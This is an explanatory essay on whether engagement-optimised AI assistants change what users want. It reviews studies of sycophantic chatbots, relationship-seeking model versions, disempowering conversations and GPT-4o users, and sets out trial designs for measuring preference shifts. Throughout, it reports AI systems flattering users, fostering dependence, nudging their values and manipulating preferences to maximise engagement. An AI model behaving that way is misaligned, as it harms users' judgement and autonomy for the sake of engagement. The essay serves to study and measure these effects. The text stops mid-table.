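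These results are correlational. Users' behaviour predicted the outcome about as well as ChatGPT's did. Sharing problems, for example, was associated with 1.91 times the odds of choosing an AI. Someone who is becoming more willing to confide in ChatGPT will probably tell it about more problems, which gives it more feelings to validate. Validation could therefore be a result of the change in preference, a cause of it, or both.

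### Flattery and the people it is compared with

Researchers have to vary validation themselves to find out what it causes. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 2,405 people, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In one experiment, 800 participants recalled a real conflict with someone and discussed it with an AI for eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person a model that either endorsed their behaviour or disapproved of it.

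Participants who talked to the flattering model were 25% more convinced that they were in the right than those in the other group, and 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. They also rated its replies 9% higher in quality, trusted it more, and said they were 13% more likely to return to it with similar questions. A company that selected models by ratings or return visits would therefore have a reason to prefer this one.

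The experiment is good evidence that flattery can change how people see a particular conflict, but much weaker evidence that it changes what they want from an assistant. Participants rated the model only once, after one conversation, and may already have liked being agreed with. The experiment also had no neutral model, so some of the difference may come from people's annoyance at being told they were wrong. The researchers measured whether participants intended to return, but did not check whether anyone did.

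*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) added a neutral model and a longer trial. The researchers randomly assigned 1,364 Americans to a flattering AI, a neutral AI, an AI that challenged them, or no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters such as relationships and habits. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering or had already done something possibly unwise, because flattery can do more damage there.

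Each week, participants rated how inclined they were to seek advice from their assigned AI and from close friends and family. People generally preferred friends and family, but the gap was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the flattering AI than with the neutral one. The difference appeared early and persisted. But each group was rating a different chatbot, and people with the flattering one may have just liked theirs better, so this result doesn't establish that what they wanted had changed.

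Another result is harder to explain this way, because both groups were rating the same thing, their real-life social interactions. The group with the flattering AI was less satisfied with them, averaging 5.51 out of 7 against 5.70 in the neutral group. Both groups spent about the same amount of time with others, so flattery doesn't seem to have lowered satisfaction by keeping people at home. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that an AI which makes people feel understood without effort leads them to expect more from friends and family.

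The evidence fits that explanation but is not strong. In the neutral group, participants felt 0.56 points better understood by other people than by the AI. With the flattering AI, the gap was only 0.13 points, and this narrowing statistically accounted for 41% of the fall in satisfaction. But the researchers did not vary the gap separately, so something else could have caused both changes. The difference in satisfaction was also only a fifth of a point, and the measure was exploratory. If the explanation is right, people's standards changed, and they judged similar conversations with friends more harshly than before.

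Ibrahim and colleagues also found that people preferred flattery without weeks of exposure to it. In a separate experiment, 500 people had short conversations with all three models, unlabelled, and chose one to continue with. The flattering model was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected from an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. An assistant selected to win such choices could become more flattering without changing anyone's preferences.

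### Wanting more and liking less

People can keep coming back to things they don't enjoy, which makes engagement metrics more of a concern. Psychologists distinguish liking, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from wanting, the drive to seek it out. The two usually go together, but in addiction people can want something more and more while enjoying it less.

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested whether an assistant can separate them. They used a steering vector, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it. They used it to make five versions of Llama 3.1, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The coldest was formal and avoided any relationship with the user. The warmest joked, claimed to have feelings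 and experiences, and showed a personal interest in the user. The researchers randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version and to either emotional or political topics. Participants talked with their assigned version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks.

After every conversation, participants rated the model on scales from 0 to 100. At first they found the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth session the gap had narrowed to 4 points, as ratings fell slightly for the relationship-seeking versions and rose for the others. The versions stayed the same all month, so it was the participants who changed, perhaps because the novelty wore off.

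Wanting, by contrast, increased with the relationship-seeking versions. The sadness participants reported each week when their conversations ended was 6 points higher on average with these versions, and it rose faster. At the end of the month, people who had used them were also 5.8 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future, after adjusting for how inclined they were at the start. Kirk and colleagues found no such effect a month later in a separate group that had only one conversation, so repeated use seems to matter.

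To check that people meant what they said, the researchers let them say goodbye to the AI at the end, which took extra time. Of those who had talked to it for a month, 44% did so. Their odds of saying goodbye were about twice those of people who had talked to it once, but the researchers had not randomly assigned people to the one-conversation and month-long studies.

On average, wanting and liking diverged modestly. The relationship-seeking versions were still more engaging at the end. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, so some of it may have been ordinary regret that the study was ending. Participants had a fixed schedule of conversations, so the trial doesn't show whether people who felt this way would have used the assistant more if they could choose how often to use it.

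Kirk and colleagues also looked at individuals and found that wanting rose while liking fell for 23.0% of participants, which they describe as a signal of dependency. Some people will show this combination by chance. Wanting rose for 68% of participants and liking fell for 41%, so about 28% would have shown both if the two had been unrelated. The actual figure was lower, which means liking and wanting still tended to move together. The comparison between versions is more informative. The relationship-seeking versions produced about one additional case for every 23 people who used them instead of the relationship-avoiding ones. Among people who discussed emotional matters with a relationship-seeking version, there was one additional case for every 11, compared with people who discussed politics with a relationship-avoiding version.

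The trial also found that the assistant's appeal and users' attachment to it were greatest at a moderate level of warmth, halfway between the ordinary model and the warmest version. A company that selected for either would therefore have a reason not to make its assistant as warm as possible. Letting the model remember earlier conversations had no effect on how much people liked it.

Participants did not rate the relationship-seeking versions as more helpful than the others, at the start or at the end. If the applicant reacted the same way, they might become sadder to close the window but find the assistant about as useful as before. But the trial involved conversations about emotions or politics, so it doesn't show how people would judge help with a cover letter. Using the relationship-seeking versions for a month also didn't measurably improve participants' emotional or social health.

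### Values that shift for a few minutes

A change in preference may also be brief. In *Deflecting the Value Compass*, Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026) studied what people consider important when they give advice. They recruited 200 American adults and gave each three dilemmas in turn. In one, a person must choose between a better-paid job in another city and staying in the city their partner prefers. Participants wrote advice for each dilemma and then completed a questionnaire about their own values.

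For the second dilemma only, the researchers randomly assigned 50 people to each of four groups. Three groups discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes before writing their advice. The fourth read a fixed text about it that the researchers had compiled from the three models' output. The researchers instructed the models to help people think without recommending anything or promoting any values.

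The questionnaire describes people with various goals and asks participants how similar they are to each one, on a scale from 1 to 6. The researchers combined the answers into a score for personal focus:

personal focus = (4*O* + 3*E*)/7 − (*C* + *T*)/2

*O* stands for openness to change, *E* for self-enhancement (such as achievement and power), *C* for conservation (such as security and tradition) and *T* for concern for others. Each is measured relative to the person's average rating. A positive score means someone gives more weight to personal goals than to social ones, and a negative score means the opposite.

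All four groups began with slightly negative scores, and the three AI groups had slightly positive ones after the conversations. Compared with the group that read the fixed text, scores rose by 0.43 points with ChatGPT, 0.38 with Claude and 0.31 with Gemini. Most of the change came from self-enhancement, which rose by more than half a point. Participants did not report a comparable fall in concern for others.

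The shift had almost disappeared by the end of the third dilemma, which nobody discussed with an AI, with differences from the control group of between −0.06 and +0.08 points. The third task took about six minutes, so the effect was short-lived.

The number of words a participant received from the model did not predict how far their values shifted. This is only weak evidence against the idea that longer conversations move people further, because the study could reliably detect only a slope of about 0.1 points or more per 100 words, and participants typically sent just five messages. Participants' ratings of the model, such as its likeability and trustworthiness, did not predict the shift either. If the same is true outside the study, a company could not use unusually high ratings to find the users whose values had shifted.

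Talking to the model took about four minutes longer than reading the fixed text, so some of the shift may have come from spending more time on the dilemma. Shi and colleagues asked people to choose their next partner immediately after a five-minute conversation, so that preference may fade too. The answers at the end of the 28-day trial are less likely to reflect a single conversation.

### Learning, habit, attachment or a new standard

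The researchers in these trials changed existing models' instructions, their internal activity or the conversation topic, but didn't train any assistant to make conversations last longer. The 28-day trial used GPT-4o, which OpenAI reportedly trained partly on users' choices between replies, but everyone in the trial used it, so the results can't show the effect of that training. The trials can therefore show that an assistant's behaviour affects people's preferences, but not that optimising for engagement would produce that behaviour.

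In most of these studies, the researchers also chose the topics. Someone told to discuss their feelings every day has not drifted away from a practical request by doing so. The open-ended group in the 28-day trial comes closest to testing for drift, because its members chose their own topics, but the survey compared whom they wanted to talk to, not what they had come for.

Learning explains a good deal of these results. In the five-minute experiments, people came to think better of the partner they had met, whether it was a human or an AI. Learning also fits the results by topic in the 28-day trial, since people who discussed only non-personal topics had little chance to find out how ChatGPT responds to personal problems. But people can also draw the wrong conclusion from their experience. Participants in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the flattering model more, although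 its agreement with them had not made its advice any better. Such users may still want good advice but be mistaken about where to get it.

A general habit of using ChatGPT is a less convincing explanation. If daily use alone had made people turn to ChatGPT for everything, the non-personal group should have changed too. A narrower habit of taking personal problems to ChatGPT would fit the results, but questionnaires are a poor way to detect it because people can act out of habit without preferring what they do. Participants in the daily trials were also following a schedule, so their regular use is weak evidence of what they would have done without one.

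The clearest evidence of attachment is the growing sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured. Attachment could bring people back to an assistant even as they enjoyed it less. It could also leave their standard for practical help unchanged, as the stable ratings of helpfulness suggest. An applicant attached to one assistant might keep using it for cover letters while recognising that another writes better ones.

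People may also turn to an assistant just because it is there. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users, most of whom used it mainly for practical purposes, to give up AI assistants for two weeks or one day. Those who stopped for two weeks became less lonely than those who stopped for a day, by 0.10 standard deviations, and had more in-person contact with others, by 0.18 standard deviations. Some said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues for help they would otherwise have sought from AI.

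The trial measured loneliness and social contact, but not whether people preferred AI or human company. Its results are consistent with people wanting the same things throughout and turning to whoever, or whatever, was easiest to reach. The effects were small, and differences in who dropped out may have influenced them, since 86% of the two-week group completed the final survey of the two weeks, compared with 74% of the one-day group. Still, the trial is a reason not to treat a fall in social contact as proof that someone has come to prefer an AI.

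The remaining possibility is that users' standards change. The best evidence for this is the lower satisfaction with other people in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues. The ratings that Kirk and colleagues collected over a month also suggest that people can come to judge the same assistant differently, but those people moved away from the warmer versions, which is the opposite of the shift that the cover-letter example would require. None of these trials had people rate the same reply before and after weeks of use, so none tested directly for a changed standard.

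## Finding a preference shift in feedback data

A company that runs an assistant is well placed to test directly whether users' standards have changed, because it already records what users ask for, what the assistant replies and who comes back. A change in these records may come from a change in users' standards, but it may also come from changes in the replies, the tasks or the people using the product.

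### The records needed

| Record | What it helps to establish | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Opening request | What the user came for | Earlier sessions may already have influenced it |
| Whether the assistant met the request | Whether a pleasant session was also a useful one | Users sometimes accept a faulty answer |
| Features of the reply, such as length, warmth or a closing question | What the user was reacting to | Some requests attract both warmer replies and better ratings |
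| Reactions | What the user liked at the time | Few users react |
| Later requests | Whether the user now comes for something else | Needs change when lives change |
| Returns and departures | Who is still being measured | People return out of habit and leave for many reasons |
| Delayed judgement | Whether the session still seems worthwhile once its results are known | A user who has changed will judge by the new standard |

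The company also has to link each person's records over months and match them to the version of the assistant that person was using. Otherwise it can only compare averages.

A language model can describe the features of millions of replies fairly well, a task too large for people to do by hand. In *Too Good to Be Real?* (2026), Zhang, Xiang and colleagues used a model to score answers from the websites Zhihu, Quora and Reddit for explicit reasoning, emotional appeal and striking expression. For a sample of 100 questions, the correlations between its scores and the consensus of human raters ranged from 0.87 to 0.94.

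Zhang and colleagues compared an answer's votes only with those of other answers to the same question, because a popular question attracts votes for all its answers. Chat data need a similar precaution, because someone who writes in distress will probably get a warmer reply than someone who wants a cover letter shortened, and may be more likely to press thumbs-up for reasons unrelated to the warmth.

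*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an estimate that only 1–3% of users give thumbs ratings. Nie and colleagues found that the ratio of thumbs-up to thumbs-down differed between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a user who moved from one to the other might seem to have become more satisfied. Measuring the variety of later requests, for example with intent entropy, is not enough because it doesn't show what the user has moved towards.

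### Why rising approval is not enough

Approval depends on both the reply and the standard the user judges it by. If the share of thumbs-up ratings rises, the replies may have improved, or users may have come to like replies they would once have rejected. In a log of ratings, Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories would look like an improvement in the service. Asking him whether he approves of the change would not help, because he would judge it by his new beliefs.

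Ratings of real conversations show that people can approve of exchanges that may be bad for them. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) studied conversations with Claude that might weaken users' control over their own lives. They call this disempowerment and distinguish three forms, in which a user comes to hold false beliefs, makes value judgements that are not really their own, or acts against their own values. A transcript rarely shows someone's real values, so they mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. For example, a user who repeatedly asks Claude what to say to a romantic partner and sends its messages unchanged may send something they don't mean.

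The researchers used language models to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe potential for false beliefs, appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

To find out how users felt about such conversations, Sharma and colleagues analysed a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. They compared the share of thumbs-up ratings for such conversations with the average for the whole sample.

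| Form of disempowerment | Rating when the potential was moderate or severe | Rating when there were signs that it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| False beliefs | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, writes in its summary that users tend to view these exchanges favourably in the moment but rate them poorly when they seem to have acted on them. The low ratings come from different conversations. Nobody asked the same users to rate a conversation again later, so the ratings don't show that users changed their minds. The definition also partly explains the low ratings, because the signs that a user had acted against their values often included the user saying so, with remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition".

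Users who seemed to have adopted a false belief still rated their conversations better than average, and most of those who acted on one expressed no regret and still believed it. Users who don't know they have been misled have no reason to complain, so high ratings can't rule out a harmful change that the user endorses.

The study does not show that Claude changed what people wanted from it. A false belief is different from a new standard for judging replies, and many of these users had asked for this kind of help, with questions such as "what should I do?" The study also did not compare Claude with a version trained differently.

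The researchers tested whether a reward model would favour disempowering replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to elicit such replies, generated 32 replies to each, and used a reward model trained for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to choose among them. This selection did not change the share of disempowering replies much. The reward model therefore did not show the strong preference for them that the thumbs ratings might suggest, but it did not correct the problem either.

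### A test with two fixed replies

Researchers can separate a change in users' standards from a change in the replies by asking people to judge the same replies twice. For example, a company could run a trial with 2,000 new users who want help with practical tasks, randomly assigning half to its ordinary assistant and half to one trained to lengthen sessions.

Everyone judges the same two replies to a request to shorten a cover letter, once in the first week and again after eight weeks. One reply is brief and finishes the letter. The other is warm and asks about the applicant's worries, but leaves the letter unfinished. Neither is labelled with the assistant that wrote it. All the figures below are invented.

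| | Approve of the brief, finished reply | Approve of the warm, unfinished reply | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both arms, first week | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Ordinary arm, after eight weeks | 70% | 42% | 28 |
| Engagement arm, after eight weeks | 60% | 55% | 5 |

The gap measures how strongly people favour the finished job. It shrinks by 2 points in the ordinary arm, perhaps because people get used to chatting with assistants in general. In the engagement arm it shrinks by 25 points. The difference, 23 points, is the estimated effect of the engagement-trained assistant.

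A company that looked only at approval would get the opposite impression. If the engagement-trained assistant kept writing warm, unfinished replies, approval of them would rise from 40% to 55% even though the replies hadn't improved. Average approval of the two replies would also rise more in the engagement arm (from 55% to 57.5%) than in the ordinary arm (to 56%).

With 1,000 people in each arm, the margin of error for the difference between the final gaps would be about 6 points either way, if people judge the two replies independently. If the company relied on volunteers and only 3% of people responded, the margin would be about 35 points, which is larger than the effect. The company would have to ask everyone, or at least a large random sample.

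The result would be strong evidence that the assistant had changed how people judge these replies, but would leave some doubt about why. Users might have learned that answering a friendly question leads to a better letter. To check, the researchers could ask users about earlier sessions some weeks later, including both their opinions and facts such as whether they finished the letter and sent it. If people had come to prefer warm replies while finishing fewer letters, that kind of learning would be a poor explanation.

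In Rahman and colleagues' experiment on personal values, a shift almost disappeared within one further task. Researchers should therefore wait at least a few days after the last session before running the second test, and ideally repeat the test after a longer break.

### How departures can produce the same numbers

The averages in this trial could also change because people leave. Suppose the engagement arm begins with 500 task-minded users, who strongly favour the finished job, and 500 others, who like both replies equally. Nobody's standard changes during the eight weeks, but 455 of the task-minded users stop using the assistant.

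| Users in the engagement arm | Number | Approve of the brief reply | Approve of the warm reply | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task-minded | 500 | 82% | 22% | 60 |
| Others | 500 | 58% | 58% | 0 |
| Everyone at the start | 1,000 | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Those left after eight weeks | 545 | 60% | 55% | 5 |

These are the same averages as before, to the nearest percentage point. A company would notice losing almost half its users, but smaller losses can also mislead. If only 200 of the task-minded users left, the gap would fall from 30 points to 22.5.

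The company can test this explanation if it has kept each person's first answers. If departures are the whole cause, the 545 people who stayed already had a 5-point gap in the first week. If their gap was 30 points then, they have changed.

Following only the people who stay can create a false effect. Some users will become lonelier during the trial for reasons unrelated to the assistant, and start to prefer warm replies. They might leave for a companion app if they are in the ordinary arm but stay if they are in the engagement arm. The remaining users in the engagement arm would then show a larger shift, even though the assistant had changed nobody's preferences. Random assignment makes the arms comparable only if the analysis includes everyone who was assigned, so the researchers need to send the same two replies to people who have left either arm.

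Researchers won't reach everyone who left, but they can calculate how much the missing answers might matter. Suppose 90% of each arm answered, and approval of the warm reply exceeded approval of the brief one by 28 points in the engagement arm and 5 in the ordinary arm. In the worst case, everyone missing from the engagement arm approves only of the brief reply, and everyone missing from the ordinary arm approves only of the warm one. The gaps would then be 15.2 points in the engagement arm and 14.5 in the ordinary arm, so the difference between the arms would almost vanish. If slightly more than 10% were missing, it could reverse. This worst case is very unlikely, but it shows why answers from the people who left would be valuable.

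A similar problem arises when the people who give feedback change. Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common in rated conversations between late 2024 and late 2025. They couldn't determine why. Users may have become more willing to discuss sensitive matters, or more vulnerable users may have started giving ratings.

Better models could also have contributed, because users have fewer basic failures to complain about. Suppose 10 of every 1,000 rated conversations are disempowering and 500 are complaints about basic failures. If the failures stop and users no longer rate those 500 conversations, the disempowering share doubles from 1% to 2%, although there are still 10 disempowering conversations.

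### The people who stayed with GPT-4o

It is hard to tell whether the last users of GPT-4o had come to prefer it over time or were the ones who had preferred it all along. In the months before its retirement in February 2026, paying subscribers could use it only by choosing it over the newer default. OpenAI (2026) reported that 0.1% of users still did so each day, which *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) estimated could be about 100,000 people. Some were trying to recreate the model.

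Many users protested on the social network X under the hashtag #keep4o. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, collected 61,846 of their posts from 6,270 accounts, dated August 2025 to March 2026, and used a language model to sort them by content. About 22,900 posts gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, and each could count towards two categories.

| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts that gave a reason |
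|---|---|
| Trust or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Its style or the quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent alternative | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical values | 25% |
| Personalised support or a shared history of work | 11% |

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) studied 1,482 English posts from nine days in August 2025. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work or other practical purposes, including 6% that did both.

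These posts could come from people whose preferences GPT-4o had changed. Someone might have started using it for practical work, grown used to its warmth over many months, and come to find any other manner cold. This would resemble the shift in the cover-letter example, since OpenAI had reportedly trained GPT-4o partly on users' choices between replies and credited it with increases in daily use.

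But the posts could equally have come from people who liked that manner from the start. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, more than half of participants chose a flattering model after only short conversations. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, so the group that remained could be explained if one user in a thousand had liked the manner unusually strongly from the start. Once GPT-4o was no longer the default, people without a strong preference would mostly have stopped using it, leaving those who liked it most.

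Some users may have had neither experience. A writer who used GPT-4o for ideas could object to GPT-5 because they found it less creative, even though their standard hadn't changed. OpenAI says some subscribers who asked for GPT-4o back needed more time to move tasks such as coming up with creative ideas to another model.

The posts aren't enough to determine which explanation is right. The people who wrote them chose to speak up, and Lai notes that people writing for a public audience may exaggerate grief or anger. Accounts in Wu's collection averaged about ten posts each, so a few committed people could strongly affect the percentages. Most importantly, the posts don't show what these people wanted when they first used GPT-4o.

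OpenAI might have such a record in users' choices between pairs of replies. If it kept these choices and can link them to accounts, it could check whether the people who used GPT-4o until the end had already preferred warmer replies in their first weeks. If they had, selection would explain much of their loyalty. If their preferences had started out like everyone else's and then shifted towards warmth, the case that GPT-4o changed them would be much stronger, though not conclusive, because users weren't assigned to it at random.

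### Giving both groups the same assistant afterwards

A trial can also test for lasting changes in behaviour without asking people to rate anything. In *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, Google researchers Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) describe a way to do this for advertisements. People who see many poor advertisements may learn to ignore them, so showing more could raise revenue at first but reduce it later. The researchers wanted to measure this learning separately from the immediate effect of showing more advertisements.

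Two randomly assigned groups saw different versions of the search page, usually for about three months, and then both saw the same version. Any difference that remained between the groups had to come from their earlier experience. Comparing the groups during the trial would not have worked, because a version's immediate effect changes with the season and with other updates to the page, and even a small change can hide the effect of learning.

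Suppose sessions in the invented trial average 15 minutes in the engagement arm and 5 in the ordinary arm. The company then gives everyone the ordinary assistant, and the averages become 7 and 5 minutes. Eight minutes of the original 10-minute difference came from how the engagement-trained assistant behaved during the trial. The remaining 2 minutes came from a lasting effect of the trial on users, provided that dropouts had not made the two groups different.

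This method gives no results until the trial is over, so Hohnhold and colleagues added another comparison that works while the trial is running. Each day, they gave the new version to a fresh random sample of people who normally had the old one, and compared them with people who had been using the new version all along. Both groups saw the same version that day, but only the second group had long experience of it.

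In ten such experiments, people's willingness to click on advertisements moved gradually towards a new level. The paper *Focus on the Long-Term* found that the quality of the advertisements people had previously seen or clicked on drove the change. Google then roughly halved the number of advertisements on its mobile pages over two years, which the researchers say was good for both users and the business.

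This is strong evidence that a product can change how people respond to it later, and that a company can measure the change. It does not show that their preferences changed. Someone who learns that the advertisements are useless may ignore them but still want the same things as before. The extra 2 minutes in the invented trial could also come from habit, from having learned what an assistant can do, or from a new wish for companionship. The company could narrow down the cause by repeating the test with the two fixed replies while everyone has the same assistant.

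To use this method for chat, researchers would have to turn off the assistant's memory or ask people to start afresh. Otherwise, its memories of earlier conversations would still make it treat the two arms differently after the switch. Also, only people in the engagement arm could notice the switch, and they might react to losing a familiar assistant, as many GPT-4o users did. In the daily comparison, the fresh sample is the group that encounters something new. If both comparisons gave similar results, novelty would be a less likely explanation.

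Google identified people by cookies, small browser files that they can delete. *Novelty and Primacy* (2021), a paper on estimating long-term effects in online experiments, warns that deletion biases estimates of learning because it can move people between groups. Accounts last longer, but a person may have separate ones for work and home. Hohnhold and colleagues measured groups rather than individuals, so their results can't show who has changed.

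GPT-4o's retirement was not such an experiment, even though it moved people to the same newer models. The people who had stayed with GPT-4o differed from other users before the switch. According to OpenAI, business and education customers also kept GPT-4o inside custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April. They could be compared with people who lost it in February, but someone using a custom tool at work is probably a poor match for someone talking to ChatGPT at home.

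### Inferring preferences from choices

The methods described so far need either a survey or an experiment. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose inferring users' preferences from the choices in existing logs, then predicting, before anyone uses a new recommender, how it would change those preferences. They tested this only on simulated users, whose true preferences they knew.

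At each step *t*, the recommender offers a user a set of items and the user picks one. A list of numbers, *u*ₜ, represents the user's current preference, and another list, *x*, represents an item. The item's value to the user is *u*ₜ · *x*, calculated by multiplying each number in one list by the corresponding number in the other and adding the results. This value is higher when the item matches the preference more closely.

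The researchers can't observe *u*ₜ in a log, so they need a rule that connects it to choices. They assume that the probability of choosing an item is proportional to

(the item's share of the set) × e^(β *u*ₜ · *x*).

β measures how consistently users choose what they value most. If β is 1 and two equally common items have values of 2 and 1, the user picks the higher-valued one 73% of the time. If β is 0, the user picks at random.

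A neural network estimates a user's next preference from their past choices. The choice rule turns that estimate into a prediction of the next choice, and training improves the network by comparing its predictions with users' actual choices. To forecast the effects of a new recommender, the researchers let it offer items to the network's simulated user. They add the simulated choice to the user's history, estimate the next preference, and repeat.

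#### Comparison with natural drift

People's preferences also change without a recommender's influence, so a forecast of change is not enough to isolate the recommender's effect. Carroll and colleagues therefore estimate how the same users' preferences would change if the recommender showed them items at random, which they call the natural shift. This is a rough substitute for what they would like to know, which is how someone's preferences would develop if they could see and consider everything available.

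They then judge the items a user chose by three standards: the user's preference at that moment, the initial preference, and the preference the user would have had after natural drift. If *n*ₜ is the preference after natural drift, the recommender's distance from it is

*D* = Σ (*u*ₜ · *x*ₜ − *n*ₜ · *x*ₜ), summed over the steps.

A large distance means the chosen items please the person the user has become much more than the person they would otherwise have been. The researchers calculate the distance from the initial preference in the same way. In the cover-letter case, this would mean judging the applicant's later sessions by their standards from the first week.

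#### Scores with and without the penalty

In the simulation, a user's preference is a direction on a circle, and everyone starts near 130 degrees. The researchers made users' choices more predictable near 80 and 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving people there. They trained one recommender by reinforcement learning to maximise engagement over time. They trained another on the equally weighted sum of the scores by all three standards, which penalises it for changing users in ways that neither their initial preferences nor natural drift would support.

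| Standard used to judge the chosen items | Score without the penalty | Score with the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Preference at that moment | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial preference | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| Preference after natural drift | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Sum (from unrounded scores) | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender moved users' preferences far from where they began and concentrated them in one region. Users came to value the recommended items highly, but those items had almost no value under their initial preferences and negative value under the preferences they would have had after natural drift. With the penalty, users' preferences stayed much closer to both of these.

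The rise from 6.33 to 16.05 is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised recommender was trained to maximise that sum. The individual scores are more useful because they show that a recommender could avoid most of the shift and still please its users, although engagement fell by 30%. The paper calls this a slight expense, but it might not be slight for a company that earns money from engagement.

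Those results assume perfect knowledge of how users change. When the researchers trained the recommenders on the network's simulated users instead, the true sums were 3.36 without the penalty and 15.52 with it. The network's estimates were 7.17 and 15.15, which ranked the two recommenders correctly but put the harmful one's sum at more than twice its true value. A company could use such estimates to decide which version to examine more closely, but a good score would not prove that a version is safe.

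#### Assumptions that could fail in chat

The choice rule is the most doubtful assumption. If a user who picked the better of two replies 73% of the time now picks it only 50% of the time, the rule implies that they value both equally. But they might have stopped reading carefully and started choosing at random, in which case β has fallen and their preference hasn't changed. Similarly, if a user stays in a conversation on impulse or out of politeness, a rule that treats staying as a choice will wrongly imply that they like the conversation.

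In the simulation, the network estimated preferences nearly as well with a somewhat inaccurate choice rule as with an accurate one. Less accurate rules also predicted users' choices less well. Because a company can observe those choices, it could use its prediction errors to look for a better rule. But a rule that predicts choices well can still be wrong about why users make them.

Most chats also don't offer the user a set of items to choose from. The assistant gives one reply, and the user can write anything or leave. Choices between two replies fit the model much better, but they are a small part of most people's use. The company would also need varied data, because the network can only predict the effects of an unusually warm assistant if some past users have had one, or something close to it.

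Natural drift is also harder to define for an assistant than for a feed. A feed can show random posts, but an assistant that gave random answers would be useless, and people's reactions to it would be poor evidence of how they would otherwise have changed. A more sensible comparison is the trial arm that uses an ordinary assistant. It would show how the engagement-trained assistant's effects differ from the ordinary one's, but it wouldn't measure natural drift, because the ordinary assistant influences people too.

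Finally, measuring how far preferences move from their natural drift doesn't separate harmful changes from welcome ones. A strong penalty on that distance might discourage an assistant from showing an applicant that it can check a letter against the job advertisement. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their method will penalise some harmless changes. They also chose a simulation in which changing users' preferences benefited the system, so their results don't show how often this happens with real users.

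### Privacy and mistakes about intent

The most useful record is one person's requests and judgements over months, which is also among the most sensitive. Sharma and colleagues could analyse only single conversations because of privacy restrictions, and Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for a limited time. The researchers used software that grouped conversations and summarised the groups, so they did not read individual users' chats. These measures protect people, but they prevent researchers from finding out whether someone who asked for help with a letter in January wanted something else by June.

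A company could ask volunteers to let it follow them. It could also store only the few labels it needs, such as the kind of request and whether the assistant met it, and delete the text. But volunteers may differ from other users, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that people may talk to a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them. People who leave may also ask the company to delete their data, which would remove some of the most important cases.

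The records could also be misused. A list of users who have come to prefer warm, unfinished replies would help researchers measure a shift, but a company could also use it to find the users who are easiest to keep talking. In the simulated therapy experiments by Williams and colleagues, a model learned to treat vulnerable users differently from the others. Companies should therefore keep the results of a shift test out of the data they use to train or personalise the assistant.

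Researchers also have to decide what each user wanted, usually with a language model's help. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, more than 95% of the model's labels were within one severity level of a human's. This is a lenient measure on a scale with only four levels, because it counts "none" and "mild" as agreement. The initial filter also missed just over a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe signs. Mitchell and colleagues caution that a model's inference of a person's psychological state from their writing is at best a weak approximation that may not hold in other contexts.

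The classifier's mistakes are most misleading when they are more common in one arm than in the other. Suppose 10% of sessions in each arm really drift away from the opening request, and the classifier detects 90% of these. In the ordinary arm it also wrongly flags 5% of the other sessions. In the engagement arm it wrongly flags 10% of them, because users answer a friendly assistant with thanks and small talk while still working on their letters. The measured rates would be 13.5% and 18%, and the company would wrongly conclude that its assistant had increased drift by a third.

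To correct for this, reviewers could check a random sample of sessions from each arm and estimate the two error rates separately. Ideally they would not know which arm a session came from, but this is hard to arrange because they have to read the assistant's message to know what a user meant by "Yes, please", and its tone may reveal the arm. It would also help to ask some users at the end of a session what they had come for and whether they got it.

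## What to optimise instead

Anyone who replaces time spent with a better measure has to decide whether it should reflect the user's judgement before, during or after the assistant changes what they want. People often make this choice without noticing when they pick a measure. A survey at the end of a month, for example, records the user's opinion after the assistant has had that month to influence it.

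Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives for a system whose user can change, and they find a fault in every one. A simplified version of the cover-letter case shows how the main ones differ. The applicant has ten sessions. At first, they value a brief session at 3 points and a long, friendly one at 2. Having one friendly session makes them value each later one at 10, while a brief session is still worth 3.

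| Whose judgement counts | Ten brief sessions | Ten friendly sessions |
|---|---|---|
| The applicant's at the start | 30 | 20 |
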